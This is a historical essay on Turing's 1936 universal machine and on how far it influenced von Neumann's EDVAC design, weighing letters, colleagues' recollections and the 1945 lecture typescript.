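# Alan Turing and John von Neumann: universal machines and early machine intelligence

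## The universal machine and Turing's two years at Princeton

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician who in 1936 described the universal machine, an imaginary device that could carry out any calculation for which someone can write exact rules. John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-born mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey. In 1945 he wrote the most influential early design for an electronic computer, called the EDVAC. Computers built on that design hold their instructions in the same memory as the numbers they work on, an arrangement now called the stored program. Turing's universal machine also reads its instructions from the same tape it works on, and historians disagree about whether von Neumann got the idea from him. The two men met in Cambridge in 1935. Turing spent the academic years 1936–37 and 1937–38 in Princeton, and von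 Neumann then offered him a job.

### The decision problem

Turing came to machines through a question in logic. First-order logic is a formal language for statements built from words such as "not", "and", "for all" and "there exists", with fixed rules for deriving one statement from others. The Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem") is the question of whether a mechanical method can determine if any given formula of this logic is provable. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed it in a 1928 textbook in terms of validity, meaning truth under every interpretation. Kurt Gödel's 1929 completeness theorem makes the two versions equivalent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains.

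Von Neumann had thought about the problem years before Turing. In a 1927 paper on Hilbert's programme, he guessed that no such method existed and added that nobody had any idea how to prove it. Turing learned of the question in 1935 from the mathematician Max Newman's lectures at Cambridge and worked on it alone until April 1936, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*.

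To prove that no mechanical method exists, one first has to define a mechanical method. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from a person calculating with pencil and paper. Such a person can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. For example, nobody sees immediately whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Turing also assumed that the person has a finite number of relevant "states of mind", because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. He then broke the work into steps so small that a simple device could carry out each one.

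### The machine that prints 0 and 1

That device, now called a Turing machine, has an endless tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. A scanner sits over one square at a time. The machine has a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules specifies whether to print or erase a symbol, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

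Turing's first example is a machine with four rules. It starts on a blank tape and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, leaving an empty square after each digit. The table below follows Copeland (2004), who relabels the four states a, b, c and d in *The Essential Turing*. The last two columns show each rule in short form and in Turing's code.

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state | Short form | Coded form |
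|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | print 0, move right | b | a-0Rb | DADDCRDAA |
| b | blank | move right | c | b--Rc | DAADDRDAAA |
| c | blank | print 1, move right | d | c-1Rd | DAAADDCCRDAAAA |
| d | blank | move right | a | d--Ra | DAAAADDRDA |

The short form has five parts in a fixed order: present state, scanned symbol, symbol to print, direction of movement, and next state. A dash stands for a blank. The second and fourth rules print nothing, so Turing wrote them as if the machine replaced a blank with a blank.

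In the coded form, Turing wrote the first state as DA, the second as DAA, and so on. A blank became D, the symbol 0 became DC and the symbol 1 became DCC. In the first rule, DA is state a, D is the scanned blank, DC is the 0 to print, R is the move and DAA is state b. Each D marks the start of a part, and the number of As or Cs after it identifies the state or symbol. The same few letters can therefore describe a machine with any number of states.

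Turing joined the coded rules with semicolons and called the result the machine's standard description:

`DADDCRDAA;DAADDRDAAA;DAAADDCCRDAAAA;DAAAADDRDA;`

Replacing A with 1, C with 2, D with 3, R with 5 and the semicolon with 7 turns the string into a 47-digit whole number beginning 3133253117. Every machine has such a number, so a machine that works on numbers or strings can work on descriptions of machines, including its own.

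### How the universal machine imitates it

The universal machine is itself a Turing machine with a fixed table. An operator writes the string above on its tape, and the universal machine keeps a running record of the imitated machine on the tape after the string. The first entry records the imitated machine's starting position, in state a and scanning a blank. The universal machine then repeats the following cycle.

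1. It marks the state and scanned symbol in the latest record. At the start these are DA and D.
2. It works back through the coded rules from the last one, comparing the first two parts of each with the marked pair, until it finds a match. Here only the rule for state a matches.
3. It marks the rest of that rule, which specifies what to print, which way to move and which state comes next. Since the rule involves printing 0, it prints a plain 0 at the end of its own tape.
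4. It writes out a new record of the imitated machine's tape, with the change made: the printed 0, then state b, then the blank square now under the scanner.

On the next round the marked pair is DAA and D. The matching rule prints nothing, moves right and leads to state c. On the round after that, the third rule matches, and the universal machine prints a 1. It continues this way, very slowly, and the plain digits it leaves between its records are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the same sequence that the four-rule machine prints.

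The universal machine's own table never changes. To imitate a different machine, the operator changes only the string, which is why Copeland calls the universal machine the stored-program computer in abstract form. The historian Leo Corry (2017), in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, objects that Turing's machines of 1936 were purely mathematical and that nobody at the time read them as plans for equipment. Turing did mention levers and wheels in a French summary of the paper, but Corry takes the phrase as a figure of speech. He also cites a footnote in which Turing treated a printed symbol as a set of points and measured the distance between two symbols by how much ink would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. An engineer would hardly have written this footnote, but it is evidence only of how Turing was thinking in 1936. It does not settle what a later reader with electronic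 parts could have taken from the design.

### Why no method exists

Turing used the universal machine to answer Hilbert's question. He was interested in machines that print digits for ever, like the one above, which he called circle-free. He called a machine circular if it prints only finitely many digits. Turing then supposed that a testing machine could take any standard description and decide whether the machine it describes is circular or circle-free. He combined this imagined tester with the universal machine to make a new machine, H.

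H tests each whole number in turn to see whether it describes a circle-free machine. When H finds the nth such machine, it imitates that machine as far as its nth digit and adds that digit to its own output. Every test and every imitation ends, so H itself must be circle-free.

But H eventually reaches its own number. The tester cannot label H "circular", because H is circle-free. If it labels H "circle-free", H has to find a certain digit of its own output by imitating itself up to that digit. The imitation reaches the same instruction, which starts another imitation, so H never produces the digit and is therefore circular. Both labels lead to a contradiction, so the tester cannot exist.

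Turing reached the Entscheidungsproblem in two further steps. He first showed that no machine can decide whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0, because such a machine could be used to build the impossible tester. He then showed how to write, for any machine, a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when that machine ever prints a 0. A method for deciding provability would therefore also decide whether any machine ever prints a 0, so no such method exists.

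### Cambridge, 1935

Turing first encountered von Neumann's work outside logic. In October 1933 he wrote home about a prize book from his old school. His mother later identified it as probably von Neumann's treatise on the mathematics of quantum mechanics. The letter is in *AMT/K/1* at King's College, Cambridge.

Turing's first published paper, of 1935, improved a result of von Neumann's. An almost periodic function need not repeat exactly but keeps coming close to it. In 1934 von Neumann had extended the idea to functions defined on a group, which is a collection of operations, such as rotations, that combine by fixed rules. Since the order of combination can matter, the definition has a left-hand and a right-hand version, and Turing proved the two equivalent. He had the paper ready in April 1935. On the 30th of that month von Neumann began a course of lectures on the same subject at Cambridge,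 and the two men met during his visit.

On 24 May 1935, while von Neumann was still in Cambridge, Turing told his mother that he had applied for a visiting fellowship at Princeton. In July, von Neumann wrote to Oswald Veblen, a Princeton colleague, that Turing would come the next year and was quite promising. The two men could also have discussed the Entscheidungsproblem, which Turing had just met in Newman's lectures and on which von Neumann had published, but neither left an account of such a conversation.

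A year later, in May 1936, Turing decided to go to Princeton for a different reason, which was that the logician Alonzo Church was there. Turing learned that month that Church had just published his own proof, by another route, that the Entscheidungsproblem has no solution. He wrote home on 29 May that he and Newman thought the two methods different enough to justify printing both papers.

### A cool reception

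Turing arrived at Princeton at the end of September 1936. He studied under Church and took his doctorate in 1938, as Princeton University's *Alan Turing and Princeton* confirms, though some accounts wrongly name von Neumann as his supervisor. In his first letter from Princeton, on 6 October, Turing listed distinguished mathematicians there, putting von Neumann first and including Albert Einstein and Hermann Weyl. He then regretted how few "logic people" remained. He named Church, as well as four logicians who had left, but not von Neumann. Corry thinks Turing had good reason to leave him out, because von Neumann had stopped working on the foundations of mathematics after Gödel's results of 1930.

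At Church's suggestion, Turing lectured on computable numbers to the university's Mathematical Club on 2 December 1936. According to Copeland, the London Mathematical Society had published the first part of his paper on the subject on 30 November, and the rest followed on 23 December. Few people came to the talk. Turing told his mother on New Year's Day that one needed a reputation to get a hearing, and that the better-known G. D. Birkhoff had filled the room a week later with a lecture people laughed about afterwards.

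By 22 February 1937 Turing had received two requests for copies of the paper, one from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite at King's College and one from Heinrich Scholz in Germany. He took some comfort from these, but the reception in Princeton disappointed him. He had expected at least a few remarks from Weyl, who had once worked on closely related questions. He did not complain of silence from von Neumann, and Corry infers that he had expected no reaction from him. Church coined the term "Turing machine" in his 1937 review of the paper, and that October Scholz sent Turing a printed German summary of it.

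### Von Neumann's reference

Turing had meant to go home after one year. In February 1937 the Dean of the Graduate College, Luther Eisenhart, and his wife pressed him to stay, and the Dean hinted that Turing would get a Procter Fellowship, worth $2,000 a year, if he applied. In May Turing decided to apply.

Von Neumann wrote a reference for Turing on 1 June 1937. He said he knew Turing very well from Cambridge in 1935 and the past year in Princeton, and he praised Turing's work on almost periodic functions and continuous groups, two fields that interested von Neumann himself. A continuous group is one whose operations can vary smoothly, as rotations through any angle do. In January, Turing had finished a paper on when finite groups can approximate continuous ones. A result of von Neumann's supplied the first step of its main proof.

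The biographer Andrew Hodges, in *What von Neumann knew of Turing in 1937-39*, points out that von Neumann did not mention *On Computable Numbers*, which had been out for about six months. He may not have read it, or he may have been vouching only for work in his own current fields, which is how he worded the sentence. The omission is therefore better evidence of his interests in 1937 than of his ignorance of the paper, but it is still evidence against the idea that the two men spent that first year eagerly discussing universal machines.

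Von Neumann also sent Turing a handwritten letter about group theory, addressed to King's College, that gives no year. An editor pencilled in "1951?". Hodges connects its contents with Turing's work of 1938, while other historians date it to December 1935, when the two were corresponding about groups.

### The relay multiplier

In the autumn of 1937 Turing began work on an electric multiplier for enciphering messages. It used relays, which are switches that an electric current opens or closes. A network of relays can do binary arithmetic if open and closed switches stand for the two binary digits, because the rules for combining binary digits match the rules of logic for "and", "or" and "not". As Hodges reconstructs it, the user would feed in a number as currents at a row of input terminals, the relays would open and close, and the enciphered number would come out.

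Turing had been thinking about ciphers for a year. On 14 October 1936 he told his mother that his current work had suggested a code that was very quick to use and almost impossible to break without the key. He expected he could sell such codes to the British government, but doubted whether doing so was moral. The multiplier does not appear in the catalogue's summaries of his letters home. Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, attributes the story to Malcolm MacPhail, who knew Turing at Princeton and helped with the project. It is uncertain how much of the device Turing finished, and Corry writes only of its "possible construction".

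Hodges considers the multiplier the closest Turing came before the war to giving his ideas on computation a practical form. Corry replies that Turing left no sign of seeing it that way. It did one job and stored no instructions. Back in Cambridge in 1939, Turing planned a second calculating machine, with gearwheels modelled on a tide predictor, for a single problem about prime numbers. Newman, however, said in an interview decades later that Turing had been interested in building a universal machine "right from the start". Newman was close to Turing and in a position to know, but he was speaking after such computers had become familiar. Neither of the machines that Turing worked on before the war was a step towards one.

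### The job offer

Turing wrote to his mother in May 1938 that Princeton had accepted his thesis, much lengthened at Church's suggestion. He added that he had been offered a job as von Neumann's assistant at $1,500 a year and had decided not to take it. The salary was $500 less than the Procter Fellowship. The archive at King's College, Cambridge, dates the letter (*AMT/K/1/68*) 17 May, whereas Copeland's edition prints it under 7 May. Corry puts the offer in April. It probably came after 12 April, because Turing reported that day that he had asked the Dean about American jobs and heard that there were none at present.

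In *Beyond the Turing machine*, a page of the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, Hodges writes that von Neumann's offer to Turing had nothing to do with computing. He attributes it to Turing's research on continuous groups, then von Neumann's main field, and thinks it unlikely that the two ever discussed computing. Von Neumann's 1937 reference, written less than a year before the offer, supports this explanation of the offer well because it names the work he valued. He had also not yet taken up calculating machines. It is harder to establish that the two never discussed computing. Hodges has suggested elsewhere that von Neumann knew of *On Computable Numbers* by 1938, and the two men could have talked about the paper even if it was not the reason for the offer.

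Turing's letter of 12 April 1938 casts doubt on the usual explanation for his refusal, that war was coming and he went home to face it. He reported that King's College had renewed his fellowship after he sent a cable to get a definite answer. His father had written to him about finding a job in America, and Turing had made his enquiry mostly for his father's information. He thought it unlikely that he would take an American post "unless you are actually at war before July", so war was the one circumstance in which he might have stayed.

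Turing wrote this before the offer reached him, and his May letter gave no reason for declining, so his motives must partly be inferred. But the renewed fellowship gave him a secure place at the college where he had made his career, and he had never been keen on a long stay in Princeton. In February 1937 he had complained that everyone he knew there would be leaving and that he did not care for a long summer there. Corry also gives the fellowship and this reluctance as the likely reasons. Turing may well have wanted to be in England if war broke out, as it did in September 1939, but he did not say so in these letters.

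Twenty-seven of Turing's letters to his mother survive from the Princeton period. Together with the reference, they show that he and von Neumann had known each other since 1935, that they shared an interest in groups and almost periodic functions, and that von Neumann thought well enough of him to want him as an assistant. The letters are poor evidence of what the two men discussed, because Turing wrote mostly about hockey, the abdication of Edward VIII and his own prospects, and had little reason to tell his mother what a colleague had said about logic. The reports that von Neumann talked about Turing's machines before the war come from colleagues who wrote them down decades later.

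## What von Neumann and his colleagues said about Turing's part

Much of this testimony comes from an inquiry by Brian Randell, a professor of computing science at Newcastle upon Tyne. Around 1971 Randell was choosing documents for a book on the origins of computers, from Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century calculating engines to the first practical stored-program machines of 1949. A colleague who saw the list asked why Turing was missing. Randell recalled in *A Turing Enigma* (2012) that he had left Turing out because he thought the 1936 paper was purely theoretical and Turing's later computer work came too late to include.

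Randell then came across a claim by Lord Halsbury, a British official whose agency had helped pay for early computers, that Turing and von Neumann had met during the war and given each other crucial ideas. Randell wrote to Halsbury and to people who had known Turing or von Neumann, and printed their replies in *On Alan Turing and the Origins of Digital Computers* (1972). Before publishing, he sent a draft to everyone he quoted, for comments and permission. Some of them could say little, because the British government still kept its wartime codebreaking machines secret. In January 1972 the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, turned down Randell's request to declassify them.

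Later interviewers and historians found more witnesses. The table lists the main ones in the order in which they spoke.

| Witness | Connection to the events | Date of statement | Period concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Newman | Turing's teacher and wartime colleague | 1955 | First electronic computers |
| Julian Bigelow | Chief engineer of von Neumann's Princeton computer | 1971 and 2002 | Princeton computer project |
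| Herman Goldstine | Von Neumann's collaborator on the EDVAC and at Princeton | 1971 | 1936 to 1945 |
| Stanley Frankel | Worked with von Neumann on computing at Los Alamos | 1972 | 1943–44 |
| Arthur Burks | Worked on ENIAC and the Princeton design | About 1977, and 2001 | 1944 to 1946 |
| Stanislaw Ulam | Mathematician and colleague of von Neumann | 1979 | Up to 1939 |
| Barkley Rosser | Logician and former student of Church | 1979 | 1936 to 1938 |

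### Frankel, Bigelow and Ulam

Frankel knew nothing of the meeting that Halsbury described, but he wrote to Randell that by about 1943 or 1944 von Neumann knew very well how important Turing's 1936 paper was. He said von Neumann had introduced him to the paper and urged him to study it. Randell's report follows the order of his inquiry and places Frankel's letter before the draft went round, so the draft did not prompt the letter.

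Von Neumann became a consultant at Los Alamos, the atomic bomb laboratory in New Mexico, in September 1943. In the summer of 1944, he first heard of ENIAC, the electronic computer then being built at the University of Pennsylvania. If Frankel's date is right, von Neumann already valued Turing's paper by the time he began designing electronic computers.

Frankel also reported that von Neumann had firmly told him that "the fundamental conception is owing to Turing", except where Babbage, Babbage's collaborator Ada Lovelace and others had anticipated it. Frankel suggested calling von Neumann the "midwife" of the computer rather than its father, a title he thought von Neumann would have refused. He gave no date for the remark about credit, which von Neumann could have made after 1945. Frankel described the conception as a computer that stores its program and can modify it while running. Turing's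 universal machine of 1936 never changes the rules on its tape, so Frankel was attributing a feature of later computers to the paper. His memory of being urged to study the paper is better evidence than his account of its contents.

Bigelow told an interviewer in January 1971 that von Neumann's understanding of the stored program came partly from Turing's work. He called the universal machine "the germinal idea" and recalled that von Neumann told him to read the 1936 paper early in the Princeton project. Von Neumann began planning that project in the summer of 1945, after writing the "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", the design at the centre of the dispute. Bigelow knew at first hand what von Neumann recommended to his engineers at Princeton, but he could only infer what von Neumann had been thinking when he wrote the report a year earlier. Still, Bigelow and Frankel worked for von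 Neumann in different places, and both remembered him telling them to read the same paper in mathematical logic, so he very probably thought it was relevant to their work.

In April 1979 Ulam told Hodges, who was writing Turing's biography, that he suspected von Neumann had known of the 1936 paper by 1939, but could "not answer for sure". If he was right, von Neumann learned of the paper within about two years of writing the 1937 reference that left it out. Von Neumann took up electronic computing five years after 1939, and Ulam's letter is not evidence of what he did with the idea then.

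Goldstine told Randell that von Neumann had followed Turing's work with interest at Princeton in the 1930s. Goldstine did not know von Neumann in those years, so he must have heard this from someone else. He drew no conclusion about whether Turing influenced the EDVAC, and remarked only that Turing's work on computers came after von Neumann's.

### Newman and Burks

The earliest statement in the table, from Newman's 1955 obituary of Turing, is evidence against Turing's influence. Newman wrote that the new computers were in principle realisations of the universal machine, "though their designers did not yet know of Turing's work". This may be true of J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, the engineers who led the ENIAC project, but if Frankel is right, von Neumann already knew of Turing's work. Donald Michie, who had worked under Newman on the codebreaking machines, told Randell that the remark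 was misleading about electronic computers in general. He thought it was fair if "computer" meant a stored-program machine, because he credited the stored-program idea to Eckert and Mauchly.

Burks wrote in 2001 that Turing's work had "absolutely no influence on the design of the Von Neumann Machine". He was closer to the EDVAC than any other witness except Goldstine. He had a doctorate in philosophy and had studied with a logician, as he told Nancy Stern in a 1980 interview. Unable to find a teaching post in 1941, he took a summer engineering course at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School, which then hired him. He worked on ENIAC there, took the minutes when von Neumann met the EDVAC group in March and April 1945, and later joined von Neumann at Princeton.

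About 1977, however, Burks had told another interviewer that ENIAC's organisation sometimes puzzled von Neumann, because it was not natural for somebody who had come to machines from mathematical logic "and a knowledge of Turing machines". Both statements can be true, since a designer may know a theory without taking any of his design from it. But in the earlier interview Burks was using von Neumann's knowledge of Turing machines to explain how von Neumann expected a computer to be organised, which is a kind of influence even if von Neumann copied nothing.

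Burks could report what the group discussed, but he did not see the work von Neumann did alone, including work on the EDVAC's control scheme. In February 1945 von Neumann wrote to Goldstine from Los Alamos that he was still working on this scheme, the part of the design where Turing's idea would have been most useful.

### Late recollections

In 2014 the historian Edgar Daylight objected to relying on memories of this kind. He argued that the witnesses were describing, decades later, a success story they had taken part in. He added that they were in no better position than people today to identify what only a few men like Turing and von Neumann knew.

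Colleagues' memories of who had read Turing can be wrong. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts cited Turing in their 1943 article on idealised nerve cells, but a friend who had helped draw its figures recalled in *Warren and Walter* that neither man knew of Turing's paper when they wrote the article. The friend believed that Pitts first learned of the paper in 1944.

Copeland's side can reply that Frankel, Bigelow and Burks all worked beside von Neumann. This answers Daylight's second point, but only for what von Neumann told them. Frankel, for example, could remember being urged to read a paper without reconstructing von Neumann's thoughts. The reply does not support broader verdicts, such as Bigelow's "germinal idea" or Burks's "absolutely no influence", because no colleague could observe those things directly. Burks's denial is also as late as the other testimony, and he made it about 24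 years after his remark about Turing machines.

Daylight has since moved some way towards accepting that Turing influenced von Neumann. In 2020 Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley published extracts from the High Speed Computing lectures, an undated typescript in which von Neumann explains the universal machine. Daylight responded with the working hypothesis that Turing's writings had shaped von Neumann's approach to computer architecture. He still saw no reason to think that von Neumann, or anyone else, had needed Turing's paper to arrive at the stored-program computer.

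### Von Neumann's own words

On 29 November 1946 von Neumann wrote to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He credited "Turing-cum-Pitts-and-McCulloch" with a "great positive contribution". They had shown, he wrote, that a suitable mechanism, and specifically a neural one, could do "anything and everything Brouwerian". He added that even "one, definite mechanism" could be "universal". The mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer accepted only what someone could construct step by step, so von Neumann probably meant anything that a definite procedure can produce. He was discussing how to study the nervous system, and he went on to recommend starting with simpler things, such as viruses and self-reproduction.

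In a 1948 lecture at the Hixon Symposium, von Neumann outlined a general theory of automata that built on the work of Turing and of McCulloch and Pitts. By "automata" he meant any systems, natural or artificial, that process information by fixed rules. In a 1949 lecture he said Turing's research was important because it proved that one properly designed machine, given suitable instructions, can "do anything that can be done by automata at all".

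In *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (HuffPost), Copeland quotes the 1946 and 1949 passages and concludes that von Neumann was "very clear in attributing credit to Turing" for the stored-program universal computer. He also quotes Frankel's sentence about the fundamental conception but leaves out the exception for Babbage and Lovelace. In *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*, Copeland and Sommaruga (2015) argue more broadly that most histories exaggerate von Neumann's contributions relative to Turing's.

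Haigh and Priestley read the same statements as credit for Turing's contribution to a theory of automata. In a passage that Daylight quotes, they write that von Neumann freely acknowledged this contribution but "made no such connections in his discussion of computer design".

The 1949 sentence gives Copeland's reading some support. Electronic computers are automata in von Neumann's sense, so he was talking about them too, and he singled out the ability to use new instructions instead of building a new machine, which is what makes them so useful. But he did not mention the EDVAC or explain where its design came from.

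The quoted passages from 1946 and 1949 also don't mention keeping instructions in the computer's memory. In the notes to his 2014 article, Daylight cites Hodges for the point that a machine can be universal in Turing's sense whether its instructions are on an external paper tape or in internal memory. Daylight also objects to Copeland's description of the stored-program universal computer as a single invention of 1936. Von Neumann could therefore admire Turing's proof of universality and still have reached the stored program by another route.

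Haigh and Priestley's reading is closer to what von Neumann wrote in these passages. But none of the passages is a history of the EDVAC, so his failure to name Turing as a source for it is weak evidence that Turing was not one. Frankel is the only witness in the table who reported hearing von Neumann credit Turing with the basic idea of the computer itself.

### Halsbury's wartime meeting

Halsbury published his claim in 1959. When Randell asked him about it in 1971, Halsbury could not remember where he had heard it. He added that Turing and von Neumann each had "half the picture in his head", and said he believed both were working on the mathematics of the atomic bomb. Von Neumann was, but Turing's known war work was on ciphers and speech scrambling.

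Other wartime colleagues of Turing's were divided. Michie believed the story. The statistician I. J. Good said a meeting would not surprise him, and he too suspected that a small part of Turing's American visit concerned the bomb. Tommy Flowers, the engineer who built the Colossus codebreaking computers, was inclined to discount it. None of them could confirm that the two men had met.

Turing and von Neumann had opportunities to meet during the war. Turing reached the United States in November 1942 and spent that month and December in Washington with the Navy's codebreakers. Von Neumann was then a consultant to the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, whose offices were in the codebreakers' building. Turing moved to Bell Laboratories in New York in January, and von Neumann arrived in London on 16 February 1943.

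Turing returned to England in March and went back to Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre between Oxford and Cambridge. Von Neumann stayed in England until late June and was often in Oxford and Cambridge. At the end of March he told Veblen that he was about to spend a weekend with Newman, who worked closely with Turing at Bletchley and had a house near Cambridge. Nobody has found a record of Turing and von Neumann meeting during this time, though they could easily have met through Newman. Their first documented meeting after 1938 was in Princeton in January 1947.

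The timing also counts against what Halsbury thought the two men exchanged. Von Neumann traced his interest in computing machines to his 1943 visit to England, when he saw an accounting machine at the Nautical Almanac Office in Bath and helped to write a program for it on the train back to London. He did not hear of electronic computing until the following summer. According to Copeland, Turing realised that electronics could make a universal machine fast when he saw Flowers's equipment in 1944. So in the months when the two men were near each other, neither yet had the knowledge that Halsbury thought he contributed, though they could still have talked about the 1936 paper.

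Goldstine did not mention a wartime meeting in his letter to Randell. The omission proves little because, as Good pointed out, secrecy might have kept von Neumann from telling Goldstine about any such conversation.

### Rosser's memory of Princeton

According to the historian William Aspray's summary of his 1979 interview with Rosser, von Neumann was attracted to Turing at Princeton and disputed his view on "the computer and the brain". The two are supposed to have discussed it many times while Turing was finishing his dissertation. If so, they were talking about machines and minds by 1938, and Hodges is wrong to think it unlikely that they ever discussed computing.

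Nobody has confirmed Rosser's story independently, and he was probably not in Princeton for most of the period. Turing's letter home of 6 October 1936 lists him among the logicians who had already left. Rosser may have heard about the arguments from Church or seen some of them on a visit, but he was speaking about forty years later. His wording is also suspiciously modern, since in 1938 a "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations. *The Computer and the Brain* is the title of von Neumann's last book, published in 1958. Rosser may have remembered real conversations about Turing's machines and described them in that book's terms.

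## What the computer design papers of 1944–1946 show

Before he worked on the EDVAC, von Neumann had studied the automatic calculators of the day. In the spring of 1944 he contacted the builders of two relay computers, Howard Aiken at Harvard and George Stibitz at Bell Laboratories. He also spent two weeks at Los Alamos running cards through IBM's punched-card machines. That August he described a Stibitz computer to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Each of its instructions specified two registers (places that hold a number), an operation such as addition, and a third register for the result. Aiken and Stibitz had started their projects without knowing Turing's work, so von Neumann had seen coded instructions in machines developed independently of the 1936 paper.

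ENIAC was much faster than the relay computers, but its operators had to move cables and set switches for each new problem. Eckert and Mauchly were already planning the EDVAC as an all-purpose successor when von Neumann first visited them. By November 1944 he was advising the group, mainly on the memory and on logical control, the part of a computer that reads instructions and has them carried out in order. Reading instructions from paper tape would slow an electronic computer down, so the group needed a way to supply instructions as fast as numbers.

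### The First Draft

In the First Draft, which Goldstine circulated in June 1945, von Neumann described a computer that holds instructions and numbers in one large electronic memory. The rest of the computer consists of a central control, a central arithmetic part, and equipment for input and output. The control fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and has the arithmetic part or the memory carry it out. It then moves to the next instruction, unless the program calls for a jump.

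Because the instructions are stored in memory as coded numbers, the computer can also change them. Suppose it has to add a hundred numbers stored in places 200 to 299. The programmer writes one instruction to add the number in place 200 to a running total, and another that raises the 200 in the first instruction to 201. The computer can add the whole list by repeating these two steps, so the programmer doesn't need to write a hundred separate instructions. Von Neumann allowed programs to change the place number, or address, in an instruction but not the operation, so a program could not turn "add" into "multiply".

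Haigh (2014), in *Actually, Turing Didn't Invent the Computer*, sorts the contents of the First Draft into three groups: electronic hardware with a very large memory, the machine's division into units that do one thing at a time, and the form of the instructions. Von Neumann wrote little about the electronics and stopped before explaining in detail how the control would work.

Historians also dispute how much of the design was von Neumann's own. Goldstine circulated the report with only von Neumann's name on it, and the resulting quarrel broke up the EDVAC group. Some historians think von Neumann mainly wrote up what Eckert and Mauchly had worked out, while others, like Burks, credit him with the first coherent plan of the whole machine. The surviving records are inconclusive. The dispute also affects Turing's claim to credit, because if Eckert and Mauchly had the idea of a shared memory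 before von Neumann joined them, von Neumann's reading of Turing cannot explain it.

The table compares some of the main ideas in the First Draft with Turing's paper and with the machines von Neumann knew by the end of 1944.

| Idea in the First Draft | In Turing's 1936 paper? | In machines von Neumann knew? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mechanism that carries out coded instructions | Yes, the universal machine | Yes, the relay computers |
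| Instructions and data in one rewritable store | Yes, on one tape | No |
| Numbered places in memory | No | Partly; Stibitz's instructions named registers |
| Programs that change addresses in their own instructions | No | No |
| Electronic components | No | Yes, ENIAC |

The shared store is the only feature that appears in Turing's paper and in none of the machines. Haigh rejects even this resemblance, arguing that Turing's machine had no internal writable memory and took its instructions from a tape. But the universal machine writes on the same tape that holds its instructions, whereas Aiken's computer only read its instruction tape. The resemblance is real, although engineers could also have arrived at a shared store by looking for a fast place to keep instructions.

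### The citation of McCulloch and Pitts

In the First Draft, von Neumann cited only one work, McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 article on idealised nerve cells. Such a cell fires when enough of its inputs are active, unless another input inhibits it. Von Neumann used the cells as symbols for logic circuits so he could describe a circuit without choosing particular vacuum tubes.

McCulloch and Pitts argued that a network of their cells, with a tape and a scanner, could compute whatever a Turing machine could. Since they cited Turing, von Neumann had a reference to the 1936 paper at hand when he wrote the First Draft. Haigh thinks the First Draft would have been the same if Turing had never written his paper, except perhaps for the nerve-cell notation.

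### The third High Speed Computing lecture

Priestley found the typescript of von Neumann's High Speed Computing lectures among Goldstine's papers in Philadelphia. Errors such as "finary" for "binary" suggest that somebody else typed it. In the first two lectures, von Neumann surveyed calculating equipment, from desk machines to vacuum tubes, and blamed the slow progress of fast computing on the lack of logical control. He opened the third by calling the development of a computer "a problem in logic". He then introduced Turing's and Pitts's systems of logic, which he said "could be used in building a computing machine".

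Von Neumann described a Turing machine as a permanent apparatus with a changeable tape. He said the analogy to a high-speed computer "breaks down" because a Turing machine may take infinitely many steps, and nobody can wait for ever for an answer. He also said that Turing had proved a universal machine possible, though common sense might suggest otherwise, and he called the idea "simple and neat".

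Von Neumann's warning was about unlimited running time, and he had not yet reached the universal machine when he gave it. Haigh (2020), in *New evidence re von Neumann's view of Turing in 1945*, reads too much into the warning by taking it as a sign that von Neumann did not think Turing's work was a useful template for a real computer. Daylight, writing online as egdaylight, adds that engineers expect every mathematical model to have limits and use such models anyway.

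Von Neumann also said that a universal machine needs no more than 700 internal states, fewer than Turing had estimated. Turing's paper contains no such estimate. Von Neumann may have misremembered, or he may have heard a figure from Turing, in which case the two men had discussed the universal machine at Princeton or during the war.

He then gave more than twice as much space to Pitts. He explained that Pitts's work was of interest because a circuit of vacuum tubes could imitate an idealised nerve cell. His examples included a counter, a binary adder, and a circuit that stores a digit.

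The adder takes two numbers one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right. One group of cells gives 1 if exactly one of the two digits is 1. A second group combines this result in the same way with any digit carried from the previous pair. The adder adds 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary) as follows.

1. The right-hand digits are 1 and 1. The adder gives 0 and carries 1.
2. The next digits are 1 and 0. The first group gives 1, which combines with the carried 1 to give 0, and the adder carries 1 again.
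3. No digits remain, so the adder gives the carried 1. The answer is 100, or 4.

The typescript breaks off soon afterwards, before von Neumann gets to logical control.

### The date of the lectures

Haigh and Priestley first suspected that von Neumann had given the lectures in January 1945, because their circuits are simpler than those in the First Draft. They then settled on the summer or autumn of 1945, after he had written the First Draft. Their main evidence is a letter from Goldstine to von Neumann of 15 May 1945. Goldstine sketched an adder that Eckert and Mauchly were patenting, and Haigh and Priestley think it closely resembles the one in the lecture. He also suggested putting arrowheads on the lines between cells. The lecture diagrams have these arrowheads, but those in the First Draft do not.

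Haigh and Priestley found some support in the notebook of Calvin Mooers, who worked on a computer project for the US Navy. In late October 1945 Mooers recorded that von Neumann had reviewed work by Turing and Pitts and then lectured on his instruction code.

In 2023 Copeland and Zhao Fan challenged all of this evidence. They pointed out that Goldstine's adder handles carried digits differently and cannot add because of mistakes in the drawing. Goldstine wanted arrowheads to show the direction of a connection, but in the lecture arrowheads distinguish inputs that stimulate a cell from those that inhibit it. Mooers's note, they argued, shows only that von Neumann talked about Turing and Pitts more than once.

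Copeland and Fan also found five pages of von Neumann's pencilled notes. The first page is headed "L A December 2, 1944", where "L A" probably stands for Los Alamos. The notes include a version of the lecture's adder with five cells and a delay device. In the lecture, another cell replaces the delay device. The notes also include adders with four and fourteen cells.

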